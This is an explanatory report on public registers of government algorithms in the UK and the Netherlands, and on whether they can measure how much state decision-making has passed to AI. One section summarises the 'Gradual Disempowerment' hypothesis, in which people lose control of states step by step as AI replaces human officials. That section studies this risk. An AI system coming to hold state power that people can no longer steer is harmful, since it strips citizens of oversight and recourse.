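# Public registers of automated government decisions as measures of how far states delegate to AI

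## What registers record and what delegation to AI means

An algorithm register is a public list in which government bodies describe the algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI) systems they use. Some countries call it an inventory or a repository. Each entry usually covers one system or one use of a system. It gives the system's name, the body that runs it and its purpose, and fuller registers also describe the data it works on and the part that officials play. Governments publish registers mainly so that the public can scrutinise how the state uses automation. Since the lists are official and many public bodies contribute to them, researchers might also use them to estimate how much of the state's power to decide has passed from people to AI systems.

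Far more governments use AI than keep a register of it. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in which 35 of 36 countries used AI in at least one area of government. Only three of them had a compulsory repository of uses, and ten more had one to which agencies could contribute voluntarily. *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena, 2024) identified 75 active repositories worldwide, including those of cities, universities and civil society groups. The repositories included systems that only inform an official's decision as well as systems that make one.

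### Who fills in a register and who reads it

Amsterdam and Helsinki launched the first city registers on 28 September 2020. Floridi, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service*, counted five entries in Helsinki's and three in Amsterdam's, and described the listed systems as ordinary digital technology for matters such as parking and maintenance reports. Haataja, van de Fliert and Rautio (2020) explained the reasoning behind the two registers in a white paper from the same month, *Public AI Registers*. They argued that people hold officials to account for government decisions and should be able to do the same when an algorithm automates those decisions, which requires understandable, current information about the algorithm.

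The team that runs a system writes its register entry, with help from the supplier. The form that Haataja and colleagues proposed covers the system's purpose and effects, the people accountable for it, its data and processing, discrimination, human oversight, risks and the explanation of outcomes. In the human oversight section, the team describes how a person can intervene and what training that person needs. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026) point out in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* that the body that registers a system is typically also the one that uses it, and that the rules require no independent check.

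One entry in the Dutch national Algorithm Register, *Overview of the status of those affected*, describes a system, in use since December 2021, that checks the status of parents harmed by the country's childcare benefits affair and flags where they are getting stuck. The entry is in the category "impactful algorithms" and mentions a data protection impact assessment.

Scandals over automated decisions pushed governments towards disclosure. The Dutch tax authority's anti-fraud policy, which relied on a risk-detection algorithm, wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 benefit recipients as deliberate frauds, according to *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023). Australia's Robodebt scheme generated false welfare debts. In England in 2020, the exam regulator's algorithm lowered 39.1 per cent of the A-level grades that teachers had predicted (Research Professional News,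 2020).

The link between scandal and register is clearest in the Netherlands. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), parents, journalists, politicians and oversight bodies could not get meaningful information even about the existence of the tax authority's risk model. In *Motie van het lid Klaver c.s* (2021), a parliamentary motion filed under the inquiry into the affair, Klaver, Azarkan and colleagues asked the government for a register of its algorithms, their purposes and their data, so that everyone could watch for discrimination. The secretary of state cited that motion in the letter announcing the national register, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2022). The connection is looser in Britain. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the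 OECD's AI policy site, uses the exam grades and Robodebt to illustrate why the country needed its transparency standard of November 2021.

Haataja and colleagues hoped that citizens, journalists, researchers, politicians and campaigners would read the registers. There is little evidence that these groups get much out of them. For *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) interviewed 27 people at Dutch public organisations, oversight authorities and watchdog groups, and found that the organisations disclosed selectively and that the outside users did not find the registers useful. She did see a possible disciplining effect on the organisations themselves. An official at the Dutch competition and consumer regulator, for example, told NL Digital Government, a government website, that filling in the register had forced her colleagues to decide what they counted as an algorithm. Floridi had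 gone further in 2020, arguing that it does not matter whether anyone checks because the mere possibility improves conduct.

That may be true of conduct, but it is less reassuring about registers as measures of delegation. A public body that fills in a register to improve its own practices, or because it might be watched, has little reason to report information that only an outside analyst would want, such as how many decisions a system was used in last year.

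### One benefit claim, from application to appeal

Suppose a tenant applies online for housing benefit. The agency's software compares her stated income with her tax record, finds that they match, and starts the payments. This is an automated decision because it takes effect without an official judging the individual case.

Suppose instead that the figures differ. Another system gives the claim a risk score, moves it up a queue and recommends refusal to an official, who then refuses the claim. This is an AI-assisted decision, meaning one that an official takes after a system has scored, sorted or summarised cases or recommended an outcome. The term applies whether the official spends an hour on the file or two minutes, though the recommendation probably has much more influence when the official spends two minutes.

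A decision is operational if it concerns a particular person, organisation or case. A policy decision sets rules, budgets or priorities for many cases. For example, parliament makes a policy decision when it sets an income ceiling for housing benefit. Choosing the risk score above which a claim goes to an official is also a policy decision, even if it looks like a technical setting and a contractor chose it.

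Discretion is a decision-maker's freedom to choose between outcomes within the rules. Checking that a tenant is over 18 involves no discretion, so software that does it takes over some clerical work but hardly any power. Judging whether she had a good reason for applying late involves a lot of discretion. Automation can also remove discretion without giving it to a machine. The Robodebt inquiry found a set of business rules with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Caseworkers could no longer use their judgement in individual cases, and the people who wrote the rules gained control over all of them. This shifted power within the state, but it is doubtful whether it shifted power to AI.

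Political delegation to AI here means transferring the state's power to make operational or policy decisions from people to AI systems. What counts as AI is contested. Peljto and colleagues note that the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 place linear and logistic regression, two standard statistical methods, outside the legal definition of AI. A register that adopts this definition could omit a simple scoring formula that decides thousands of benefit claims, while including a chatbot that doesn't decide any claims.

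The tenant now appeals. The reviewer may have the power to read her file, disagree with the refusal and grant the benefit, or may only be able to send the claim back through the same system. Critics in Australia say that the second arrangement already exists there. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) states that a reviewer can only order a fresh assessment, after which the system decides again. In *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat*, Chaney (2026), a member of the Australian parliament, writes that officials have little capacity to override new tools in aged care and disability support. Both sources are advocacy and describe particular programmes. The software and its score may be the same under both arrangements, and the agency could describe them in identical words in a register, even though a person has the power to decide only under the first.

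People also need grounds to appeal a decision. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2023) observed that Robodebt's letters did not explain the debts, so recipients could not tell whether a debt was wrong or unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which reported almost three years after the first city registers appeared, recommended a clear path to review, a plain-language notice on departments' websites wherever they automate decisions, and access for independent experts to the rules and algorithms.

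The remaining term is coverage, the share of the systems in use that appear in a register. If the housing agency runs four systems and lists only the income check, its coverage is one quarter, however many claims that check handles. Outsiders cannot work out coverage because they lack a count of all the systems in use. Some gaps are deliberate. The European Union's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems, but Peljto and colleagues note that systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section the public cannot see.

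### Gradual disempowerment and the state

Much of the interest in measuring delegation comes from a hypothesis about where it could lead. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them in its institutions, without any AI system seizing power or any sudden jump in capability. On their account, economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and the institutions depend on human labour and thought, so whoever runs them has to keep people reasonably productive and willing. Once AI can do the work, that dependence fades and deliberate steering becomes harder. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become irreversible and could end with people unable to secure even their basic needs.

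The argument about the state starts from governments' dependence on their citizens. Governments need taxes, and Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue and can be less responsive to people whose taxes they do not need. The profits of AI companies could become a similar source of revenue. Governments also need soldiers and police, who may refuse an order and who come from the same population it would harm, and officials and judges, who apply the law with discretion.

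This last dependence is the most relevant to registers. The official who accepts the tenant's late application changes one outcome. A government that relies on many thousands of such officials has to contend with their judgement whenever it acts, which it does not have to do with software. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate because rival states do, because it will cost less in the long run, and because AI systems, as long as they stay under control, do not build their own power bases or defy superiors out of conviction. In the milder outcome they describe, services improve and elections continue, but politicians rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. In the severe one, the state tries to preserve itself and treats its citizens as an inconvenience to manage.

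If elections, courts and constitutions are the main reason states respond to their citizens, states might keep responding after they stop needing people's labour. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that states' implicit dependence on their citizens matters more than voting, and the history they cite makes this plausible without settling it. The oil comparison is relevant to taxation but much less so to discretion, because an oil-rich government still has to hire clerks and police officers. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even totalitarian states have needed human agents. No state has yet run without them, so this part of the hypothesis has no precedent, and evidence would have to come from watching the change as it happens.

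They propose several political indicators: the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it; the role of AI in legal processes, policy formation and the security apparatus; and how effectively traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. For companies, they suggest a more exact measure, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. They suggest no such fraction for governments and name no data source for any of the political indicators.

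Registers might fill part of that gap because they are public, follow a set form, and attach each system to a responsible body. They can help with only one of the indicators, the role of AI, since a list of software does not show how complex a statute is or what effect a vote has. Even on that indicator, most of the information they offer concerns the administration of services, and governments tend not to disclose systems used by the security apparatus.

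### Counting systems and counting decisions

A register counts systems, but delegation depends on the decisions involved, their stakes and who could have decided otherwise. Suppose a city lists a chatbot that gives library opening hours, and a national agency lists a risk score for housing benefit. Each adds one to the total, even if the risk score is applied to 400,000 claims a year. If the agency then split its entry into five, one for each region, the total would rise by four, although the agency would handle claims as before.

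Das and Guha assembled 8,368 records on AI in 72 countries. Some sources had a row for each system and others had one for each use case or application, so they declined to treat a row as a comparable measure of adoption. They conclude that registers should be understood "not as censuses" but as the product of particular reporting arrangements. Among the records that gave a stage of development, 49.5 per cent described operational systems, and most of the rest described systems in development or on trial.

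Counting decisions instead of systems would help, but it would treat every decision as equally important. A camera system that issues two million parking fines would count for far more than one that sorts five thousand asylum claims, though few people would say the state had delegated more power to the cameras. Any delegation share, the proportion of decisions in a given area that AI settles or shapes, therefore needs some allowance for the stakes as well as figures on volume. The subjects that Das and Guha list for the 23 fields they compared include legal basis, risk and human involvement, but not the number of decisions.

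It is even harder to tell from an entry who could have decided otherwise. A field for human involvement can record that an official has the final word, but it does not show how often officials reject the system's recommendations (the override rate) or whether they have the time or the standing to reject any. The tenant's prospects depended just as much on what the reviewer could do on appeal. Of the instruments that Das and Guha compared, only the US inventory has a field for an appeal process, and agencies often leave it blank.

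## The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard

The United Kingdom's register is made up of standard forms in which public bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use. The government introduced the form, called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS, or the Standard), in November 2021 and made it compulsory for central departments in February 2024. Each completed form is called a "record" and appears on GOV.UK. The form is relevant to delegation because teams must describe how a tool fits into a decision, how often staff use it, how they review its output and how people can appeal.

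The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), its guidance for public bodies, deliberately uses "algorithmic tool" broadly to cover AI, statistical modelling and other complex algorithms. Whether a tool needs a record depends more on its use than on its sophistication, so a simple scoring formula can qualify. Software that reads handwriting probably needs no record if it digitises an archive, but it may need one if it digitises application forms, because poor performance on some people's handwriting could affect whether their applications succeed.

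### From a department's list of tools to a published record

The form has two tiers, an arrangement that came out of a study before the launch, according to the UK government's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard?* (2021). Tier 1 briefly describes, for the general public, what the tool does and why the organisation uses it. Tier 2, for journalists, researchers and campaign groups, covers who is responsible for the tool, its role in decisions, its technical design and data, and its risks. Anyone can read both tiers, but almost all the information about delegation is in Tier 2.

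The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the Standard, began the compulsory rollout in March 2024. According to GDS's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), each organisation has to identify every tool the rules cover and then publish a record for each. Under the UK government guidance, a named official in each department coordinates this work. A lead for each tool then collects information from the staff who use it, the data scientists who built it and any outside supplier, and clears the draft with relevant colleagues, who may include lawyers, press officers and senior managers. Most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information.

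The finished form goes to the team that runs the Standard, which checks that general readers can understand it and that the applicable fields are complete. The team does not check the tool itself, so if a department writes that staff review every case, nobody at GDS tests whether they do.

Coverage depends mostly on the mapping. A tool gets no record if the coordinating official does not know about it, or decides that its influence on decisions is too small to matter. Outsiders can read only the published records, not the map, so they cannot tell how many tools a department considered and left out.

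### How the form describes a decision

The guidance includes the government's own model of a full answer, a fictional example in which a council uses software to allocate secondary school places. The fields most relevant to delegation are in the part on decision-making, for which the guidance suggests about 150 words overall. GDS renumbered the form when it released version 4 in May 2025, and published records now use both layouts.

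| Field in the older guidance | Number in version 4 | The fictional council's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3.1 Process integration | 3.1 | The tool recommends an allocation, which the admissions team reviews, consulting schools where necessary |
| 2.3.3 Human decisions and review | 3.2 | Staff and schools check the allocation, a director approves it, and officers can override it |
| 2.3.4 Frequency and scale of usage | 3.3 | About 3,000 decisions a year, one for each new pupil |
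| 2.3.6 Appeals and review | 3.5 | Families have two weeks to appeal, and human officers handle the appeals |

These answers are enough to classify the tool. Officials review and approve what it recommends, so the 3,000 places are AI-assisted decisions. But the wording is inconsistent: the software makes "a recommendation" in field 2.3.1, while "the automated process makes approx. 3000 decisions" in field 2.3.4. An analyst who collected only the figures on scale would probably miscount these as 3,000 automated decisions a year.

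The answers reveal less about how much the review matters. The council expects to save four weeks' work for five full-time employees, or about 15 minutes of staff time per child, assuming a 37-hour week. The example does not state how much time remains for checking. The tool gives staff some help with checking by explaining each allocation and mapping the home addresses of successful and unsuccessful applicants.

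An override rate would be more informative, and the fictional council has the data for one. In the technical field on model performance, it writes that it counts the decisions officers override and the appeals that succeed. It publishes neither number, and the form has no field for them. If officers changed 300 of the 3,000 allocations, their review would clearly affect results. If they changed three, either the tool would be very good or the officers would be approving whatever it produced, and a reader would need the appeal results to judge which was more likely.

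The example's technical section also contains a policy decision. The allocation model works through an ordered set of objectives, which include giving children their preferred schools, reducing total travel time and keeping siblings together. Someone at the council chose that order, which affects every child in the round. Parents can do little about it by appealing, because appeals are likely to succeed only if the council has misapplied its criteria. People still set these priorities, but readers have to look under "model architecture" to find out who does.

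The tool handles the main annual admissions round, while staff deal manually with children who move school during the year and with some individual circumstances. The council does not say how many cases staff handle this way, so even this full answer does not show what proportion of all its admissions the software influences.

A team must complete the appeals field only if its tool falls under the data protection rule on decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Other teams can write a sentence explaining why the field does not apply.

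### The scale field in three published records

New claimants of Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, can request an advance while they wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to score these requests for fraud risk. In DWP's record *Universal Credit Advances Model*, published in December 2025, the field for frequency and scale contains only the words "Withheld under FOI Act - S31". DWP used the same exemption, which protects law enforcement under Section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, to withhold the model's name, its architecture and most of the information about its data.

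Some of the missing figures on scale are available elsewhere. In the field on benefits, DWP reports paying 1.4 million advances in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* estimates that the model profiled around one million people in a year. According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, DWP has told MPs that its staff rejected about 7,000 requests over three years after the model marked them as high risk.

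The published figures do not include the number of requests that the model sent to staff, so they leave the amount of human control very uncertain. Staff rejected 70 per cent of these requests, and so mostly agreed with the model's flags, if it sent 10,000 in those three years, but they rejected only 7 per cent and usually overruled the flags if it sent 100,000.

The record describes a strong safeguard. DWP mixes the high-risk requests with a control group and does not tell the official which group a request is in, what its risk rating was or that a model made the referral. Because officials cannot see the score, they cannot simply defer to it, so the rejections are better evidence of independent judgement than they would be if the system displayed a recommendation.

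DWP also writes that there is "no automated decision making" and that people make all payment decisions. Yet under model performance it compares waiting times with those for advance requests that "are approved automatically". When software approves a request without an official looking at it, that is an automated decision. DWP may have been thinking only of refusals, where the harm to a claimant is more obvious. But approvals also matter for measuring delegation, and they could well be the majority.

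DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* record, from October 2025, does include a usage figure of around 2 million messages a month. The tool scans messages that Universal Credit claimants send to their case managers and flags any that may indicate a risk of harm. It uses logistic regression, so a register limited to the European Commission's definition of AI could have left it out.

The flag changes which message a case manager opens first, so those 24 million uses are not 24 million decisions. Case managers can add or remove flags, and they still review the messages that aren't flagged. Their judgement is necessary, because in 2024 only 15.3 per cent of the messages that the tool flagged were urgent, and it missed about a fifth of the urgent ones. The order can still matter a great deal to someone in danger. But if the 24 million uses were added to a count of benefit decisions, message sorting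 would outweigh almost everything else DWP does.

*Warm Homes*, a March 2026 record from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ), describes the department's online checker for home improvement grants. The record's scale field gives around 2,000 referral requests a month, but only people whom the checker finds eligible can submit a request. The field does not count the people whom the checker tells that they do not qualify.

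This leaves out the people whose cases the software influences most. Local authorities follow up successful referrals, so officials see those cases, but someone refused on screen has to contact the local authority to challenge the result. DESNZ acknowledges that the checker will sometimes turn away eligible people and that not all of them will get in touch. The department accepted this so that it could ask users fewer questions. The checker applies fixed rules and contains no AI, so accepting these errors in an automated process was a policy decision made by people.

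A completed scale field can be difficult to use. DWP counted messages and DESNZ counted referrals, and neither figure can be used to calculate a delegation share without further work. Three records out of more than 150 are too few to establish how often public bodies complete the field.

### Which tools and bodies the rules cover

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy*, published in December 2024, sets out the current rules. A tool needs a record if it interacts directly with the public, or if it has a "significant influence" on a decision-making process with public effect. Influence is significant if a tool "meaningfully assists, supplements, or fully automates" the process, and scoring or sorting cases can be enough. Public effect includes effects on people's rights, money or access to a programme, whatever their nationality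 or location.

The Home Office, which handles immigration, has a sorting tool called CARS(V). *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, the UK government's public list of records, describes it in one line as a "semi-automated workflow routing solution". It estimates how complex a visitor visa application is likely to be from what the applicant has declared. The scope policy gives a similar example, a tool that measures a case's complexity and assigns a caseworker accordingly. That tool needs a record if the routing could affect the decision.

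The criterion of significant influence therefore covers both AI-assisted and automated decisions. The form has no box that separates them, so a researcher would have to read each record to sort them. When the UK government announced the Home Office record and several others in December 2024, it wrote that trained staff "remain behind the ultimate decision-making process" wherever civil servants use the tools to make quicker decisions. Some tools in the wider register leave less for staff to do. PublicTechnology's *The previous government spent far too long concentrating on the doomsday scenarios* (2025) reported that West Berkshire Council's software uses an online form "to automatically rule out" households that do not qualify for a larger bin. Another tool automatically assesses applications for postgraduate funding, and under the Warm Home Discount households receive energy rebates without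 applying.

The duty to report applies to ministerial and non-ministerial departments, and to central public bodies that provide frontline services or routinely deal with the public. The government started with 16 ministerial departments and the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, and left the rest for a second phase. It encourages councils and police forces to publish records but does not require them to. In its *Response* to an information request in 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which is responsible for the policy, could find only two submissions about policing. Organisations outside the Freedom of Information Act, such as the intelligence agencies, are exempt.

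The exemptions for individual tools also follow freedom of information law. Officials imagine that a member of the public has asked for a full record of the tool. They publish the whole record if they would release all of it, and they remove any parts they would black out or make them more general. If they would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, they publish nothing, although the government expects this to be rare. The government also warns departments against overusing commercial secrecy, since companies that sell software for decisions about the public should expect this openness.

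This test makes sense for transparency, but it biases measurement. The exemptions are most likely to apply to policing, fraud, borders and defence, where the state can do people the most harm, so any total based on the published figures would over-represent less sensitive services.

The policy also excludes most models that support broad government policymaking, such as forecasts of demand for a public service, because they do not influence decisions about particular people or organisations. But a tool that summarises the public's responses to a consultation does need a record, even if the summary later informs legislation, because the tool is the first to process what people submitted. The policy also gives QCovid, a statistical model, as an example of a tool within scope. The health service used it in February 2021 to add patients to the list of those it advised to shield from COVID-19.

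The rules also exclude ad hoc use of general-purpose assistants. The policy gives the example of a civil servant who uses Microsoft Copilot to transcribe and summarise meetings. Such a meeting might concern a particular person's case, and the policy doesn't say how to tell when repeated individual use becomes a meaningful part of a decision. A department could have thousands of staff using such an assistant without having to complete a record for it.

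Because departments may publish more than the rules require, the register also includes tools that seem to fall outside them. Examples are a model of the tax and benefit system, a forecast of spending on student loans, chatbots that answer staff questions about internal guidance, and a PowerPoint questionnaire that helps researchers find out whether they can use a shorter ethics review. The questionnaire counts as one record, and so does the UK government's set of "risk of reoffending assessment tools".

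### Why the number of records has grown

The first six records came from pilots in 2022, according to the British team's case study for OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory of public sector innovation. There were seven in March 2024, after the Standard had become compulsory. By January 2025 there were 33, according to *Use of AI in Government* (2025), a report by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. In May 2025 GDS counted 59, nearly all of them from the previous 12 months. *Designing transparency for government AI* gave a total of 125 in April 2026, and there were 133 by the middle of the year. In November 2026 GOV.UK's search index contained 155 record pages, according to *Document type*, a page of the site's technical documentation.

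Official statements have not always kept up with the size of the register. In a written answer to parliament on 28 November 2025, a minister gave the number of records as "over 36" (Murray, 2025, *Public Sector*), although another minister had put it at over 70 four months earlier (Clark, 2025, *Public Sector*). The lower figure may come from the GDS blog post of May 2025, which mentioned 26 recent records from central government and 10 from local and devolved bodies. "Over 36" was literally true, but anyone who took it as a current total would have thought that the register had shrunk by half.

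The 22-fold increase in under three years tracks the publication timetable and is very weak evidence of how much the state automated in that time. The government made records compulsory, departments began to list the tools they already had, and GDS gave them until the end of 2025 to publish records for every tool within the rules that they had identified by March of that year. GDS's official timeline, *Working in the open*, lists the target as met. The target did not cover tools that departments first identified after March 2025, and public bodies attached to departments were on a separate track, with a support campaign from July.

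DWP's fraud model illustrates the delay. The department had used an algorithm on Universal Credit advances since 2022, according to the July 2023 BBC article *Universal Credit*. In April 2025 a DWP minister told parliament that the department was still finalising its records (Western, 2025, *Department for Work and Pensions*). The model's record appeared that December and was counted in the 2025 total, although DWP had been scoring claimants' requests for about three years.

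It is difficult to correct for this by sorting tools according to when they came into use, because the three records described above have no field for a start date. DESNZ mentions a planned launch in April 2025, but only in the field for the model's version. DWP gives no start date for either of its tools. Publication dates are the only dates that all three records give.

The total is also unlikely to fall when automation declines. When a department retires a tool, the scope policy requires it to mark the record as retired, and the page stays on GOV.UK. The count of pages could therefore keep rising in a year when departments retired more tools than they introduced.

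The number of records a public body has also does not reflect how much power it holds. Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, an outside project, collected 136 records from 73 public bodies. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology have the most, with six each. The Money and Pensions Service, which offers financial guidance, has five, only one fewer than DWP, which decides millions of people's incomes.

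### Evidence on compliance

The National Audit Office, which audits central government for parliament, surveyed public bodies about AI for a report published in March 2024. Eight of 32 bodies said they always or usually complied with the Standard. These self-reported answers mainly reflect the period when publication was voluntary, because the report came out only weeks after the government announced that records would be compulsory.

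A year later, the Public Accounts Committee considered progress slow and concluded that too few departments were reporting openly on their use of algorithms in decisions. It asked DSIT to write within six months explaining how far departments were complying and how it would close the gaps. On 18 November 2025, DSIT wrote to the committee about the report's recommendations (Public Accounts Committee, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary*, 2025).

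The 2026 correspondence adds little. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) summarises what DSIT's most senior official wrote in May. It lists later deadlines for work on old technology, procurement and digital leadership, and reports that an update on skills is complete. The Standard is not among the subjects it lists, perhaps because DSIT regarded that recommendation as dealt with. A July letter, Mian (2026), answered the committee's follow-up question about skills.

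DSIT enforces the Standard mainly through control of funding. In *Government Departments*, another written answer, Murray (2026) explains that the Standard is government policy, not law, and that a team requesting a budget for a tool within the rules must commit to publishing a record before it receives the funds. The instructions to departments are less strict. According to the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), teams in the spending process must explain how they will meet the commitment if their request has a high risk rating or needs central control, but answering "no" does not lead to automatic rejection. A tool that a department already owns, or one that comes free with existing software, may never go through this process.

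Calculating a compliance rate would also require the total number of tools. In the same answer, Murray told parliament that there was "no single mandated reporting mechanism that centrally tallies every operational tool". Asked separately whether the government maintained a register of its AI systems, Murray pointed to the Standard. Departments must have their own lists, since they could not otherwise have met the target for the end of 2025, but GDS's timeline does not give the number of tools on them. Its description of the result as "a full picture" of central government services is too generous, because the exercise left out the attached public bodies and any tool identified after March.

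The digital rights organisation Open Rights Group reported in June 2026 that the register was missing two AI tools for asylum cases, one of which summarises applicants' interviews. The Home Office put one tool into full use in July 2025 and the other in April 2026. Both dates fall after the March 2025 cut-off, but the general duty applies to tools from the pilot stage onwards. A summary that a caseworker reads before deciding an asylum claim seems to count as meaningful assistance under the scope policy. The register already includes a comparable tool, which summarises referrals for caseworkers who consider barring people from certain work. The Home Office may have relied on an exemption, but readers cannot tell from the register whether a missing tool is exempt or was forgotten.

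Freedom of information requests are the other way to find missing systems. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, uses them to help compile its own register of automated tools in government, but the process can be slow. *Automating the hostile environment* describes how Privacy International, a campaign group, spent a year making requests before it obtained details of a Home Office algorithm that recommends migrants for immigration decisions or enforcement.

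An independent list provides a rough check on the register's coverage. If campaigners had found 40 tools that were in use and within the standard's scope, and the register included 20 of them, it would cover half of those tools. Coverage of all government tools might differ, because campaigners look for contentious systems in welfare, policing and immigration, which are also the systems departments have most reason to withhold.

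## The Dutch national register and Amsterdam's city register

When Amsterdam's city register opened in 2020, its three entries described systems for parking control, for sorting residents' reports about problems in public space, such as litter, and for scoring tip-offs about illegal holiday rentals. Helsinki's register had five entries, for three chatbots and two library systems. The Netherlands has since built a national register, in which Amsterdam has more entries than any other municipality.

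According to the parking entry, cars with cameras drove through the city, and software read the number plates of parked cars and checked them against a national record of parking rights. If the driver had paid, the process ended. If not, the images went to an inspector, who looked for an acceptable reason, such as unloading, before the city issued a fine. Clearing a driver who had paid was therefore an automated decision, while issuing a fine was an AI-assisted one. The register's form had no section for the number of cars in each group, so readers could see how the city divided the work between software and staff but not how many cases each decided.

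### The debate about the city registers

Floridi's favourable article on the two cities argued that the mere possibility of inspection improves conduct. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen replied in *Dutch Comfort* (2021), drawing on their ethnographic research into digital welfare states. They agreed that the registers could teach people a lot about how cities use AI, but doubted that registers were a good model for governing it. They objected mainly to presenting AI as normal, because they thought this stripped the systems of their context and politics, and that doing so was itself a political project. They thought it encouraged "ethics theater", a display of responsibility that can stand in for actual control. This especially worried them because automated systems had already done proven harm in welfare, and the two registers held only a small number of the cities' systems.

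In a register, a parking scanner and a welfare fraud score can have entries of similar length under the same headings, although a scanner error costs a driver a fine and an error in the fraud score can cost a family its income. The entries also describe systems the city has already chosen, so readers learn how a system works but have no say in whether the city should use it.

Floridi and his critics could both be right, because he mostly discussed how officials behave and they discussed how the public debate changes. In later interviews, Nieuwenhuizen found some support for each side: selective disclosure, but also a possible disciplining effect. Cath and Jansen's criticism matters more for measuring delegation, because a city can describe three fairly harmless systems honestly and in full and still mislead readers who take them as representative of everything it runs.

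Amsterdam has disclosed far more since then. According to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026), a page of running totals, the city had 69 descriptions in the national register on 5 June 2026, ahead of Utrecht with 45, The Hague with 43 and Rotterdam with 28. This 23-fold increase since 2020 can't measure how much the city automated, because the first three entries were only a selection. Amsterdam and Utrecht also keep their own registers, so adding the city lists to the national one would probably count many systems twice.

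### Three categories of algorithm

The national register covers ministries, agencies, provinces, municipalities and other public bodies. Official documents disagree about when it launched. A June 2025 briefing note by interior ministry officials, Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Oplegnota t.b.v. traject onderzoeken mogelijke verplichting Algoritmeregister* (2025), gives early 2023. A letter to parliament from the same ministry three months later, Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2025), gives early 2022. The register reached 1,000 entries in July 2025, so it had gained an average of either about 400 entries a year or fewer than 300, depending on which date is right.

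Public bodies place each description in one of three categories.

| Category | Descriptions on 5 June 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI system | 41 | 3% |
| Impactful algorithms | 653 | 45% |
| Other algorithms | 757 | 52% |

The high-risk category follows the EU's AI Act and includes, for instance, AI that assesses people's access to benefits. An impactful algorithm has significant consequences for people or businesses but need not contain AI. In *Algorithm registration in the Netherlands must improve* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) gives the example of simple decision algorithms that award or recover subsidies and benefits. Public bodies register other algorithms mainly to be open about them. Departments also use a fourth category, D, in their internal lists, but the dashboard does not show it.

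These categories reflect the technology and the seriousness of its effects, not who makes the decision. A high-risk system may only advise an official, while an impactful algorithm may decide cases without one.

A count of high-risk AI systems also misses decisions delegated to other algorithms. *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), a report by the Dutch national audit office (Algemene Rekenkamer), explains the difference. People write the instructions for an ordinary algorithm, such as a decision tree that applies the law to determine whether someone is entitled to an allowance, whereas an AI system learns its instructions from data. If the Netherlands automated every allowance with decision trees, officials would stop deciding those cases, but the number of high-risk AI systems in the register would stay the same. As with Robodebt, much of the power would pass to the people who wrote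 the rules.

### Human intervention and legal basis

An entry has fields for a system's legal basis and for human intervention. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines an example of a full answer in the register of a Dutch city, which it gives a fictitious name. The entry is for Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide whether people are eligible for welfare benefits. The city's register listed 18 systems in use and two retired systems.

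Avola is a business rule engine, software that applies written rules to the facts of a case. An outside contractor developed it, and legal experts check that the rules match the legislation. The entry gives the articles of law that the tool applies, the datasets it uses and the complaints procedure, and records that the city assessed the effects on privacy and fundamental rights. According to the entry, caseworkers have discretion over the final decision, so an analyst could classify these decisions as AI-assisted, if a rule engine counts as AI at all.

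The entry was much less useful for finding out what could go wrong. De Troya and colleagues held workshops, interviews and surveys with eight people from the city's staff, civil society organisations and municipal ombudsmen's offices, and asked them to map the system and the organisations around it. The participants identified hazards that they could not have found from the register alone, including wrongful refusals, declining performance and people being unable to contest a wrong decision. Eight people are too few to show how common these problems are. But the last hazard matters for the human intervention field, because the caseworker's discretion it is supposed to describe is of little help to a claimant who has no practical way to have a decision reviewed.

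The legal basis field is also hard to interpret. Verboeket and van den Brink (2026), in *Netherlands*, a survey of Dutch law on automated administration, explain that government use of algorithms has no general legal basis. Public bodies may use them to support their tasks unless a law provides otherwise, and specific legislation has sometimes come only after a system was running. The law cited in an entry may therefore authorise a benefit without mentioning the software, so a completed field is not evidence that parliament agreed to the automation.

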